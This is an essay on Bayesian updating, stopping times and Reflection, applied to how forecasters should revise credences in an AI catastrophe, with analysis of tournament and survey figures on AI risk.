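Mathematicians call a moment a *stopping time* if you can recognise it when it comes, using only what you know by then. A coherent person's average credence at any stopping time is the same as their credence now. Ten o'clock is a stopping time, and so is "10 o'clock or when the man arrives, whichever is first". At other moments the average may differ from their credence now, because the choice of moment can depend on what happens next. For example, "halfway between 8 o'clock and his arrival" is not a stopping time, because you can't tell that you are halfway until he has come. At that moment you are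 sure to favour the afternoon, since he always arrives later.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004), in *Stopping to Reflect*, brought this idea into the debate over Reflection, the principle that you should defer to your later credences. Replying to examples by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, they argued that a rational person need not follow either of the two principles he had discussed. They considered someone who learns more over time and conditionalizes, but for whom "later" is not a stopping time. Hájek drew on their paper to explain why the Cable Guy doesn't refute Reflection, which refers to a particular time. But the rule need not fail at every random time that isn't a stopping time. Nikeghbali (2005), in *Non Stopping Times and Stopping Theorems*, works out which martingales still obey the theorems at a given random time.

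Kierland and colleagues find Hájek's explanation incomplete. Suppose God tells you that at some unspecified moment you will have a credence of 40% in a claim. It seems that you should have a credence of 40% now, even though you don't know when that moment will come. So they argue that you need to know what the later credence will be, but not when you will have it. In the Cable Guy case, you know that your credence in "morning" will dip below 50%, but you aren't certain to reach any particular lower value. The cable guy might come a second after 8, when your credence has hardly moved, so lowering it to 49% in advance might already be too much.

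This reply fits with the idea of a stopping time, because you *can* recognise the first moment at which your credence reaches a given value. For example, your credence in "morning" will fall to 45% at about 8.44 a.m. if the man hasn't come by then. There is a 9.1% chance that he will have come, which would raise your credence to 100%. The average is 0.091 × 100% + 0.909 × 45%, which is 50% again. If you were certain to reach 45%, no possible rise would balance the fall, so you would have to start at 45%.

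By contrast, no moment fits the description "the first moment at which my credence is below 50%", because whatever moment you name after 8, your credence was already below 50% a little earlier. Kierland and colleagues point out that no real person could feel regret that begins without a first moment. If you check the clock once a minute, the paradox disappears, because there is a 1-in-480 chance that the man has come before your first check. Their rule is that if you are certain your credence will at some time enter a given range, but not what value it will take, your present credence must lie within that range, including its endpoints. The range from 0 to 50% includes your present 50%, so there is no conflict. If you were certain of entering the range from 0 to 40%, you couldn't stay at 50%.

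They also show that you can be nearly certain you will prefer a bet later and still have no reason to prefer it now. Suppose the man might come from 7.59 a.m. onwards. The morning now has 241 minutes and the afternoon 240, so the morning is the better bet. Yet there is a 99.8% chance that he won't arrive in the extra minute and that you will soon prefer the afternoon. Similarly, the forecaster has a 99.6% chance of being less worried in 2031 but no reason to be less worried today.

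Another reply to Hájek denies that you can be certain of regret. Restall (2006), in *On the Cable Guy Paradox*, notes that you might go out for the day, or that your friend might lock you in a cupboard, film the front door and later play you the film backwards. He admits that this hasn't persuaded people, and Hájek could stipulate that nothing of the kind happens. Rowbottom and Baumann (2008), in *To Thine Own Self Be Untrue*, use a similar reversal for a different purpose. They imagine that you learn of the man's arrival the day after his visit, from an alarm clock that runs backwards from 4 p.m. to 8 a.m. and rings when it shows the time he came. You are then certain to favour the *morning* at some point, because some of the afternoon will be ruled out before the clock rings. The man's arrival time is the same whichever way the clock runs, so a foreseeable change of mind that depends only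 on the order in which you get the evidence is no guide to when he came or how you should bet.

### The last moment before a catastrophe

The averaging rule doesn't cover the last moment before an AI catastrophe, because that moment isn't a stopping time. Nobody can recognise it as the last moment until the catastrophe has happened. Someone can therefore say, "At the last moment before an AI catastrophe, I will be much more worried than I am now," without admitting that they should be more worried already.

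Suppose a man gives an 8% chance to a catastrophe before 2051 and thinks that if one comes, it will come in 2045. He also thinks there is a 60% chance of a clear warning in 2040 if a catastrophe is coming, and a 10% chance if it isn't. By conditionalization, the warning would raise his credence in a catastrophe to 34.3%, and its absence would lower it to 3.7%.

On the supposition that a catastrophe is coming, his average credence at the end of 2044 will be

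0.6 × 34.3% + 0.4 × 3.7% = 22.1%.

If no catastrophe is coming, his credence on the last night of 2044 will average 6.8%. Weighting the 22.1% average by the present 8% chance of a catastrophe, and the 6.8% average by the 92% chance of none, gives 8%. So he can expect to be at 22.1% on the eve of a catastrophe and still be right to say 8% today. He won't know that night whether a catastrophe is coming, and will have only the warning or its absence to go by.

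His remark does reveal that he expects a catastrophe to give some warning. Our forecaster doesn't, because their only evidence is the passage of time. If a catastrophe happened without warning in 2045, the forecaster's credence in one before 2051 would have been only 1.2% at the start of 2045, about a tenth of what it was in 2027. Drivers who crash are usually in this position. Their credence in an accident stays low until the last second, then jumps if they have time to react.

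The man with the 2040 warning can plan to act if the warning comes, because he will be able to recognise it, unlike the last day before the catastrophe. He gives it a 14% chance of coming, and he already knows that it would raise his credence in a catastrophe to 34.3%.

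## When expecting to become more worried is a mistake

The man who thinks a warning may come in 2040 has already worked out what it would do to his credence, and his 8% allows for it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, found that he had made no such allowance in one of his own estimates. In a 2021 report, he gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. He also gave a 65% chance that people would by then have built the kind of AI that worried him, meaning advanced systems that make and carry out plans. If only such systems can cause the catastrophe, his credence in one, supposing that somebody builds them, was

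5% / 65% = 7.7%.

So his figures implied that, when faced with machines that surpass people in science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out well. But when he pictured that moment, he expected to be far more scared than that. He soon concluded that 5% was too low and more than doubled it.

The claim has a fixed date, so a moving window can't explain the rise Carlsmith expected. The arrival of the systems explains only the rise from 5% to 7.7%, much as the missing sign does in the waterfall example. Carlsmith didn't say what figure he expected to give once he encountered the systems, but suppose it was 30% on average. If he trusted that later judgment, he should have said at least 0.65 × 30%, or 19.5%, in 2021.

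Carlsmith thinks he went wrong because the danger was still abstract to him when he judged it. He compares himself to young men who enlist at the start of a war. Many would have agreed, if asked, that the trenches would be horrible and that some of their friends would die, but they hadn't taken it in, and they were still shocked when they got there. A person can make the same error about AI by agreeing that very capable systems will probably arrive, and then giving an estimate of the risk that fits a world without them.

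People who wait for respectable evidence can also make this mistake. Suppose someone says they will keep their credence in an AI catastrophe below 0.1% until a leading scientific journal publishes the case for worrying. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper within five years, and that it would raise their credence to 5%, their credence should already be at least 0.5%.

### A ticket sold too cheaply

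Carlsmith uses a bet on GPT-6, the future model from the earlier example, to show how the error could lose someone money. A person is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". Thinking about it from a distance, they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their overall credence is 18%. A bookmaker offers a deal in which, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, the person will sell the bookmaker a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. (This assumes the bookmaker could still collect.) The person expects to value the ticket at $20 in that situation, so they agree, expecting a $10 profit.

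GPT-6 arrives and is scary smart. The person is terrified, and their credence jumps to 50%. They now have to sell a ticket for $30 that they think is worth $50. If they buy it back for $50, they lose $20 whether or not a catastrophe follows. With a side bet like Anna's, they would lose $16 however GPT-6 turns out.

This person may not have expected to panic. If they believed that meeting a scary-smart GPT-6 would move them to 20%, they obeyed the averaging rule beforehand, then broke Conditionalization by moving to 50% when they met it. Carlsmith could detect his mistake earlier because he asked himself how worried he would be, and his answer didn't fit his 5%.

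Reaching 50% also doesn't prove that the person made a mistake. "Scary smart" doesn't specify how the model behaves or who controls it, and they will learn those details too. Their 20% could be the average of a one-in-four chance of ending up at 50% after learning the details and a three-in-four chance of ending up at 10%. They made a mistake only if they would have gone to 50% whatever the details were.

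### A run of increases

Outsiders rarely know what a forecaster expected. They see a series of forecasts, such as 10%, 12%, 15%, 17% and 20% in successive years, and have to decide whether it shows bad reasoning.

Suppose news justifies raising a forecast from 10% to 20%, but a sluggish forecaster closes only half the remaining gap each month. They will say 15%, then 17.5%, then 18.75%. After the first month, anyone who knows this habit can predict the next two moves, so the forecaster should go straight to 20%.

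But a forecaster who makes no errors can produce the same pattern. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives an example in which either AI brings about an apocalypse or someone first works out how to make it safe. Each year without a solution leaves less time to find one, so the forecaster's credence in an apocalypse rises slowly, then drops sharply if someone finds a solution.

Suppose dangerous systems will certainly arrive at the start of 2040 and cause a catastrophe before 2051 unless someone finds a solution before they arrive, and the chance of finding one is 10% in each year from 2027. A coherent forecaster starts with a credence in catastrophe of 0.9^13, or 25.4%. After five years without a solution, it rises to 0.9^8, or 43.0%. The chance of seeing all five increases is 0.9^5, or 59%, so a coherent forecaster would more often than not become more worried five years in a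 row, even though that pattern looks suspicious.

We can judge how suspicious a record is by its *likelihood ratio*, the chance of such a record from a sluggish forecaster divided by its chance from a good one. The earlier discussion of Lewis assumed a ratio of two, but the ratio depends on the question. Suppose that on some question a good forecaster is equally likely to move up or down each year. The chance of five increases in a row is then 1 in 32, or 3.1%. If a sluggish forecaster repeats the direction of their previous move 80% of the time, their chance is 0.5 × 0.8^4, or 20.5%. The ratio is 6.6, so someone who began by thinking the two kinds of forecaster equally common should now be 87% confident that this one is sluggish.

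On the question about a solution, the ratio is 1. Both kinds of forecaster go up in every year without a solution and down when one appears, so we can't tell them apart by the direction of their moves, though we might by the size. A forecaster who starts at 25.4% but moves only halfway to the justified probability each year will be at about 39% after five years, when they should be at 43%. To notice this, a critic has to know what probability the evidence justified, and then they no longer need the run of increases to make their argument.

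A steady rise can also come from counting the same evidence several times, as a commenter on the essay points out. Suppose a paper about AI risk should double a woman's odds of a catastrophe, raising her probability from 10% to 18%. She never reads it, but over a year five colleagues do, and each tells her they have become worried. If she doubles her odds every time, she ends at 78%. A friend who notices the trend and urges her to "update all the way" would push her further from the right answer, since she should go back down to 18%.

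### Testing forecasters

Predictable revisions can show up as poor *calibration*. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) describes an imaginary weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and updates the figure for the next morning's news. Someone studies the forecaster's manual and finds that, whatever data arrive overnight, the morning figure will be below 20%. If it rains on about half of the days when this happens, the morning forecasts are badly calibrated, and if it rains on fewer than a fifth of them, the evening forecasts are. A forecaster who makes predictable revisions like this can't be well calibrated at both times.

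But calibration can only be checked against many outcomes, and whether an AI catastrophe will happen before 2051 is a single question that hasn't been resolved. A forecaster could build a record on related questions, such as when a model will pass a certain test, but someone who is good at predicting test scores may still be poor at predicting catastrophes.

William Nordhaus's test for fixed-event forecasts uses only their revisions. In *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus 1987), he called a forecast weakly efficient if its errors and revisions are uncorrelated with its past revisions. Whatever the last revision was, the next should average zero, so the product of the two should also average zero. Forecasters who update too slowly fail the test because one rise tends to follow another, which makes the product positive on average. Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption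 and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests.

Skewed revisions can pass this test even if they nearly always go the same way, because it takes their size into account. In the example of the solution, the first two years bring two rises 81% of the time. The rises are 2.82 and 3.14 points, and their product is about 8.9. There is a 9% chance of a rise of 2.82 points followed by a fall of 28.24, with a product of about −80. In the remaining cases, the solution comes in the first year and the product is zero. The average is

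0.81 × 8.9 − 0.09 × 80 = 0.

The test needs enough data to include some of the rare falls. If a sample contains none, every product in it is positive and a good forecaster looks sluggish. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) proposes combining forecasts of different events, which makes the test more powerful when there are only a few forecasts of each. Combining them also makes the sample more likely to include falls.

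### Movement and uncertainty

A newer test checks whether people change their minds by more or less than they learn. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure the *movement* of a series of credences by squaring each change and adding up the squares. They measure *uncertainty* by p(1 − p), which is highest at a credence of 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. If a person's credences run from p₀ to pₙ, coherence requires that

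average of [(p₁ − p₀)² + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁)²] = average of [p₀(1 − p₀) − pₙ(1 − pₙ)].

The left side is the expected movement, and the right side is the expected reduction in uncertainty. In Augenblick and Rabin's example, a person watches two fair coin tosses and wants to know whether both will land heads.

| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.3125 |
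| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875. The person starts with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 0.1875, and ends with none.

The equality holds because, for a single step from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q), and p − q averages zero for anyone who obeys the averaging rule. The equality also holds before anyone knows the answer, which makes it useful for AI. The person who was at 42% before seeing GPT-6 had an 80% chance of going to 50% and a 20% chance of going to 10%. Their expected movement is 0.8 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.32² = 0.0256. Their uncertainty falls from 0.2436 to an average of 0.218, which is also a drop of 0.0256.

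Too much movement suggests that a person overreacts to news or forgets how strong their earlier evidence was, while too little suggests that they underreact or cling to their first impression. The test is less good at detecting worry that drifts upwards. A person at 5% who will be at 20% on average after the next step shows too much movement. A person at 60% who will be at 75% on average shows too little, and a drift that starts at exactly 50% produces neither result. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting a drift towards one outcome. The simplest is to average the revisions themselves over many independent questions and check whether the average is close to zero.

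A single slow climb in someone's credence is not enough to show that they are incoherent using any test based on movement. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If he has a 50% chance of getting through the last hundred days without one, and he does, an observer's credence in his victory rises from 50% to 100% by about half a percentage point a day. The total movement is only about 0.003, compared with an average of 0.25, yet a coherent observer would see this half of the time.

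By the same reasoning, two coherent people can change their minds about AI in very different ways. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, a LessWrong post, considers someone at 50% who moves one point at a time. Each step contributes 0.0001 of movement, so they need 2,500 steps on average to use up their uncertainty of 0.25. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, they will change their estimate almost five times a week. A commenter described someone who also starts at 50%, but thinks a catastrophe is equally likely at any time in the next ten years and expects no other evidence. That person's estimate typically moves by about a tenth of a point a week, and nearly all of the expected movement comes from the jump if the catastrophe happens. The two writers later agreed that the right frequency of updates depends on the model, though the post's author still thinks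 that people who follow AI closely will often have reason to move by a point.

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, and people whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. On average, then, these forecasters revised their forecasts too much, whereas Nordhaus's economic forecasts seemed to adjust too slowly.

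The strength of the news may explain part of the difference. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If this also holds for AI, a person whose worry rises a little with every news story may well be moving too far each time. A person who barely changed their estimate after an astonishing new model is more likely to have moved too little.

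### Errors that only hindsight reveals

All these tests assume that the data include a fair sample of what might have happened. But with AI, everyone is watching the same events. A thousand people becoming more worried after the same model release don't provide a thousand tests, just as a thousand independent forecasts of one coin toss wouldn't.

Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI progress is naturally fast or naturally slow. In a fast world, each year has an 80% chance of bringing a breakthrough, and in a slow world the chance is 40%. A breakthrough in the first year takes their credence in a fast world from 50% to 67%, and a year without one takes it to 25%. By the forecaster's own lights, the average stays at 50%. But if the world *is* fast, the average after one year is

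0.8 × 66.7% + 0.2 × 25% = 58.3%.

A historian who studies many such forecasters, each watching a different fast-moving technology, will find that they revised upwards on average. Because the historian knows that the technologies moved fast, which the forecasters were still trying to find out, they will look as if they ignored an obvious trend. But they also had to consider worlds where the technology moved slowly, and in those worlds their average forecast would have fallen to 41.7%.

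Economists have used this idea to explain the long-standing puzzle of why professional forecasters' errors are correlated over time and predictable from their revisions. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) argue in *Learning about the Long Run* that the forecasters don't know the process that generates the data. In their model, people who learn by conditionalizing, but are unsure about slow-moving features of the economy, make the same kinds of error as real forecasters of interest rates and economic growth. Farmer and colleagues also cite Cieslak's (2008) point that economists who test old forecasts often use a statistical relationship that would have been much harder to discover at the time, even if the test includes only data that the forecasters had. They conclude that errors can be predictable afterwards without being obvious mistakes that anyone could have fixed.

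Learning in simple models is fast, as Farmer and colleagues note, so those models can't explain errors that persist for decades. In the example above, ten typical years in a fast world would bring eight breakthroughs and raise the forecaster's odds on a fast world from 1:1 to 28:1. If the forecaster still made the same error after that, this defence would not excuse it. Nor does it help Carlsmith, because he could have found the problem with his 5% in 2021, using only his own figures.

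### When a later self is no guide

All of this assumes that the later credence is trustworthy, which isn't always true. Carlsmith mentions people with a fear of flying. Such a person may know that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on board. They have no reason to raise their estimate now, because their phobia will cause the change.

Reflection, the principle of matching your credence to the one you expect to have, would require them to raise it. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, therefore restricts the principle to people who are certain that what they learn will be true and that they will conditionalize on it. Hardly anyone is certain of this, so Briggs also gives a formula for everyone else:

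P(H | Pnew(H) = r) = r − D.

Here D is how much the person expects a later credence of r to exceed what their evidence will then support. If D is zero, the formula is the same as Reflection.

Briggs applies it to a magician called Persi. You are 90% sure that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and you know he is so persuasive that you will believe whatever he tells you. If he reports heads, you will become certain of heads. But today you should allow for the 10% chance that he is guessing, and a guess would be right half the time. So your credence in heads today, supposing that you will become certain of heads, should be 95%, and D is 5 points.

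The adviser who says 8% for a catastrophe before 2051, but expects to say 20% in 2031, can use the same formula. If they think all 12 points of the increase will be panic, D is 12 points and they can stay at 8%. If they think only half will be panic, D is 6 points and they should say 14% today. They need a reason to expect that much panic beyond wanting to keep the 8%, such as having panicked before over something that turned out to be harmless.

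D is negative when a person expects to lose information. In an example Briggs takes from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti for dinner. You will later forget this and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten, so your credence that you ate it tonight will fall to 10%. You should still be almost certain of it now. Likewise, suppose a researcher has spent months studying an argument about AI and expects to remember in ten years only that experts disagreed about it. The researcher shouldn't move towards that vaguer opinion in advance.

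However, expecting to be persuaded by sound reasons is not an exception. Briggs discusses a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has made a great discovery. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt such discoveries within three months, for good reasons. Briggs is surely right that she should not wait for the contrary evidence before doubting her result, because the fate of similar discoveries is evidence she already has. Likewise, someone who expects good evidence to make them more worried about AI should not keep a low estimate of the risk until they have seen that evidence.

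Van Fraassen defends Reflection without adding an exception. His hardest case is Ulysses, who believes that steering towards the Sirens' rocks would be disastrous, but expects to believe the opposite when he hears the Sirens sing. Part of van Fraassen's reply is that Reflection covers only opinions that are genuinely one's own. That excludes what people say in their sleep or under torture and, he thinks, the impulses of someone who has lost control of their judgment. If Ulysses will still be in control, van Fraassen says he should commit to changing his mind only for good reasons. Someone who made that commitment and trusted it would no longer expect to believe something silly.

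Many cases lie between a Siren's song and clear thinking. Van Fraassen mentions a diner who, after a lot of wine, is confident that he can drive home. Briggs's formula handles this case better because the diner can discount his later opinion by degrees instead of deciding whether it counts as an opinion at all. But van Fraassen's advice about commitment is useful for the adviser who fears a panic. They could write down today what evidence would justify 20%, then consult the list in 2031. If they expect this to work, they no longer expect to say 20% without good reason.

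A person can also abuse these exceptions by discounting only the later opinions they dislike. Suppose someone thinks they are equally likely to put the risk at 20% or 4% in 2031, which averages 12%. If they dismiss the 20% as panic and replace it with 8%, but accept the 4%, the average falls to 6%. Carlsmith warns against the opposite bias, in which a person defers to a more frightened later self but assumes that a calmer one has got used to the danger. He tends to trust his later self whether that self is more or less worried, since it will have seen more.

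### Thinking again about old evidence

Carlsmith raised his 5% estimate partly because he noticed what it implied. When he divided 5% by 65%, he was working out a consequence of figures he had already published, not getting new evidence about AI. The derivation of the averaging rule rules out this kind of discovery, because it assumes that a person's credences already reflect everything their evidence implies. Real people haven't worked out all the consequences of what they know, so they can improve an estimate just by thinking about it for longer.

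Under the 1/x limit, Carlsmith should have thought in 2021 that his estimate had at most a 50% chance of ever doubling. When it more than doubled soon afterwards, he asked whether he had seen enough worrying evidence to justify the increase. He thought he might have, but also that he might simply have been wrong before.

Carlsmith uses an absurd conversation to show the danger of taking early numbers too seriously. One person demands to know the chance that the next American president will be a potato, and the other reluctantly says one in 10^50, then a moment later changes it to one in 10^40. By the rule, the second person should have thought such a large rise almost impossible. But they gave the first number just to end the conversation, without a considered view of the future, and they would gain nothing by sticking to it.

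People can still apply the averaging rule to the results of their own thinking. A person might put the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2051 at 2%, but expect a month of careful study to raise their estimate to 6% on average. If they trust what they would conclude, they should say 6% now. They might expect this increase because they have seen that most people who study the question end up more worried. But that would be weaker evidence than it looks if those people took up the subject because it already worried them.

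## What surveys and forecasting panels imply about risk per year

When forecasters give probabilities for several future dates on the same day, their answers show how they expect annual risk to change, without any change of mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, collected answers of this kind in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were a mix of subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could revise their numbers until 31 October.

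The institute could not reward participants in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other participants will say.

Rose Hadshar gives the median answers in a post written with the institute. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median AI expert said 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. The median superforecaster said 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38% for the same years. A second question asked for the probability of an AI disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The experts' medians were 0.35%, 5% and 12%, and the superforecasters' were 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13%.

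To find the average annual risk between two dates, we divide the chance of surviving to the second date by the chance of surviving to the first, then convert the result to a yearly figure. For extinction, the experts' medians imply a 99.98% chance of surviving to the end of 2030 and a 98.9% chance of surviving to the end of 2050. The chance of surviving the 20 years between is therefore 98.9/99.98, or 98.92%, which is an average risk of 0.054% a year. The table gives the results for each interval, counting from the start of 2023.

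| Event and group | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI, experts | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Extinction by AI, superforecasters | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| AI disaster killing over 10%, experts | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| AI disaster killing over 10%, superforecasters | 0.0013% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Extinction by natural causes, superforecasters | 0.00005% | 0.00005% | 0.00006% |

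The experts' median forecasts imply an annual risk of extinction about 22 times as high in 2031–2050 as in the years before. Someone who held these views would expect that rise, but would also expect their credence in extinction by 2100 to fall slightly, from 3% to 2.98%, if they learned nothing by 2031 except that humanity had survived.

The last row is a useful comparison because there is little reason to expect natural dangers such as asteroids to grow from one decade to the next. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from these causes imply an almost constant annual risk, so the rise in the AI rows isn't just a side effect of asking about three dates. The implied risk of natural disasters that kill more than 10% of humanity roughly doubles, but the superforecasters' figure for AI disasters rises almost thirtyfold by 2031–2050.

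The size of the rise depends on very small probabilities. The superforecasters' 0.0001% by 2030 is one in a million, and few people can tell such a probability from one in 100,000. If their estimate had been one in 100,000, their annual risk of extinction would rise about twelvefold after 2030 instead of 120-fold. The decline in the experts' annual risk after 2050 is also sensitive to small changes. If their median for 2050 had been 0.9% instead of 1.1%, their annual risk would have been roughly level from 2031 to the end of the century.

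Spreading the experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100 evenly over the 78 years would give a 0.3% chance by 2030, about fifteen times what the experts said.

The people who scored best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates. In the top fifth, the median for extinction by AI before the end of 2100 was 0.24% among experts and 0.088% among superforecasters. Only five experts were in that top fifth, but their medians imply the same pattern as those of the whole expert group, with annual risk rising a lot after 2030 and falling slightly after 2050. The annual risk implied by the best-scoring superforecasters' medians rises throughout, as it does for superforecasters in general. Choosing whom to trust therefore changes the estimated level of risk far more than its direction. Hadshar warns that nobody yet knows whether reciprocal scoring identifies people who are accurate about distant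 events. Superforecasters may have scored well partly because they form a small community and know one another's views.

### A median forecaster may not exist

The calculations above treat each set of medians as one person's opinion. But the forecaster who gave the median answer for 2050 may not have given the median answer for 2100. Suppose three people give these probabilities of extinction.

| Forecaster | By 2050 | By 2100 | Added after 2050 |
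|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 10% | 9.9 points |
| Second | 1% | 1.2% | 0.2 points |
| Third | 3% | 3% | 0 points |
| Median | 1% | 3% | 0.2 points |

Subtracting the median for 2050 from the median for 2100 suggests that the group expects the second half of the century to add 2 points of risk. None of the three expects that, and the median of their individual figures is 0.2 points. The right method is to calculate each person's risk in each interval and then take the median. This can't be calculated from published tables of medians, so the tournament's annual figures are a rough guide to what its participants believed.

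### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

The tournament left a wide gap between experts and superforecasters. To find out why, in April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

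The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. By the end of the project, the median answer was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. But the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, reports that the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

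The second comparison changes the event as well as the period, so it doesn't show that the groups disagree mainly about when a catastrophe will happen. The bad outcomes include extinction, a fall of more than half in the human population, and a world in which people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10 (the figure was about 5.7 in 2020–2022). The sceptics' medians for the separate outcomes by 2100 are 6.5% for the two kinds of low well-being combined, 1% for the fall in population and only 0.06% for extinction.

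A survey in an appendix to the study asked about the broader set of outcomes in each of three periods, which lets us separate the two changes. The annual figures below are calculated from the survey's medians, starting in 2023 and assuming that respondents counted only the first bad outcome.

| Period | Concerned | Risk per year | Sceptical | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 0.56% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
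| 2100–2200 | 3% | 0.05% | 12% | 0.14% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 0.002% | 20% | 0.03% |
| None in 1,000 years | 60% | | 70% | |

The concerned group's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 167 times the sceptics'. For the broader set of outcomes by the same date, it was 4.6 times as high, and over a thousand years it was 1.3 times as high. On a logarithmic scale, broadening the event accounts for about three-quarters of the convergence, and extending the period accounts for the rest.

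In percentage points, however, broadening the event widens the gap from about 20 to 27, and lengthening the period then narrows it to 10. So the date explains roughly 17 of the 27 points of disagreement about bad outcomes in general. It may explain much less of the disagreement about extinction, since the thousand-year question didn't ask about extinction alone.

The sceptics' medians also can't all be one person's answers. If someone counts only the first bad outcome, their four answers must add up to 100%, but the sceptics' medians add up to 109.6%. Adding their medians for the three periods gives a 39.6% chance of a bad outcome, while subtracting their 70% median for "none" from 100% gives 30%. Adding the concerned group's medians for the three periods gives 39%, so the 10-point gap between the groups disappears under that method.

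On these rough estimates, the sceptics' annual risk in the 22nd century is surprisingly high, at about three times that of the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Some sceptics expected a long delay between AI that can do most cognitive work and AI that can control physical resources. The concerned group's answers look more like the time of perils, with a dangerous century followed by a much safer one.

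### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, who suggested the waterfall example, has led a much larger survey for the research group AI Impacts. She ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results, which come from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. TIME (2024) reported that a majority of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or something similarly severe.

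The survey contained several questions about this, and only one had a time limit. Different groups of respondents answered the first three versions below.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Time limit | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | None | 5% |
| The same | Next 100 years | 5% |
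| Human inability to control advanced AI causes such an outcome | None | 10% |
| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is extremely bad, such as human extinction, assuming it is built | None | 5% |

The equality of the first two medians doesn't show that researchers think the danger will vanish after a century. Different people answered each version of the question, and many probably gave a round number. Those who saw the first version may also have assumed their own time period.

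The third median is harder to reconcile with the first because it is twice as high, even though losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. One person can't coherently think extinction by that route is more likely than extinction by AI in general. Mentioning a particular route to disaster seems to make people judge the disaster more likely, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between the versions.

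A constant risk that adds up to 5% over a hundred years is 0.051% a year. The tournament's AI experts gave 3% for extinction by 2100, which averages 0.039% a year. If we extend their forecast to 2123 at the rate they implied for 2051–2100, the 3% becomes 3.9%, so the longer period explains a little under half of the gap between 3% and 5%. Much of the rest may be because the researchers' question also covered permanent disempowerment.

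A question about risk "within the next 100 years" also covers a moving window, but moving it by one year hardly changes the total risk unless the year dropped or the year added is very dangerous.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of 2022, so the two editions can be compared. In both years, the median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment without a time limit and 10% for the version about losing control. Comparing the 10% from one year with the 5% from the other would make it look as if researchers had halved or doubled their estimate, when neither median had changed. Comparisons with later editions also need to use the same version of the question.

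Respondents to the 2023 survey thought that, if science continued undisrupted, there was an even chance that machines would outperform humans in every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Someone whose only change of view was to expect advanced AI 13 years sooner should raise their credence in an AI catastrophe before 2051, and their estimates of annual risk for the coming decades, but leave their credence in a catastrophe at *some* time about the same. So a steady 5% on the undated question is almost no evidence of whether researchers think the next ten years have become more dangerous.

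### The median year for AGI

Some answers assume that something else happens first. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AGI. Its demanding definition requires a commercial system to outperform a highly skilled professional at nearly all the economically useful tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median year as 2050.

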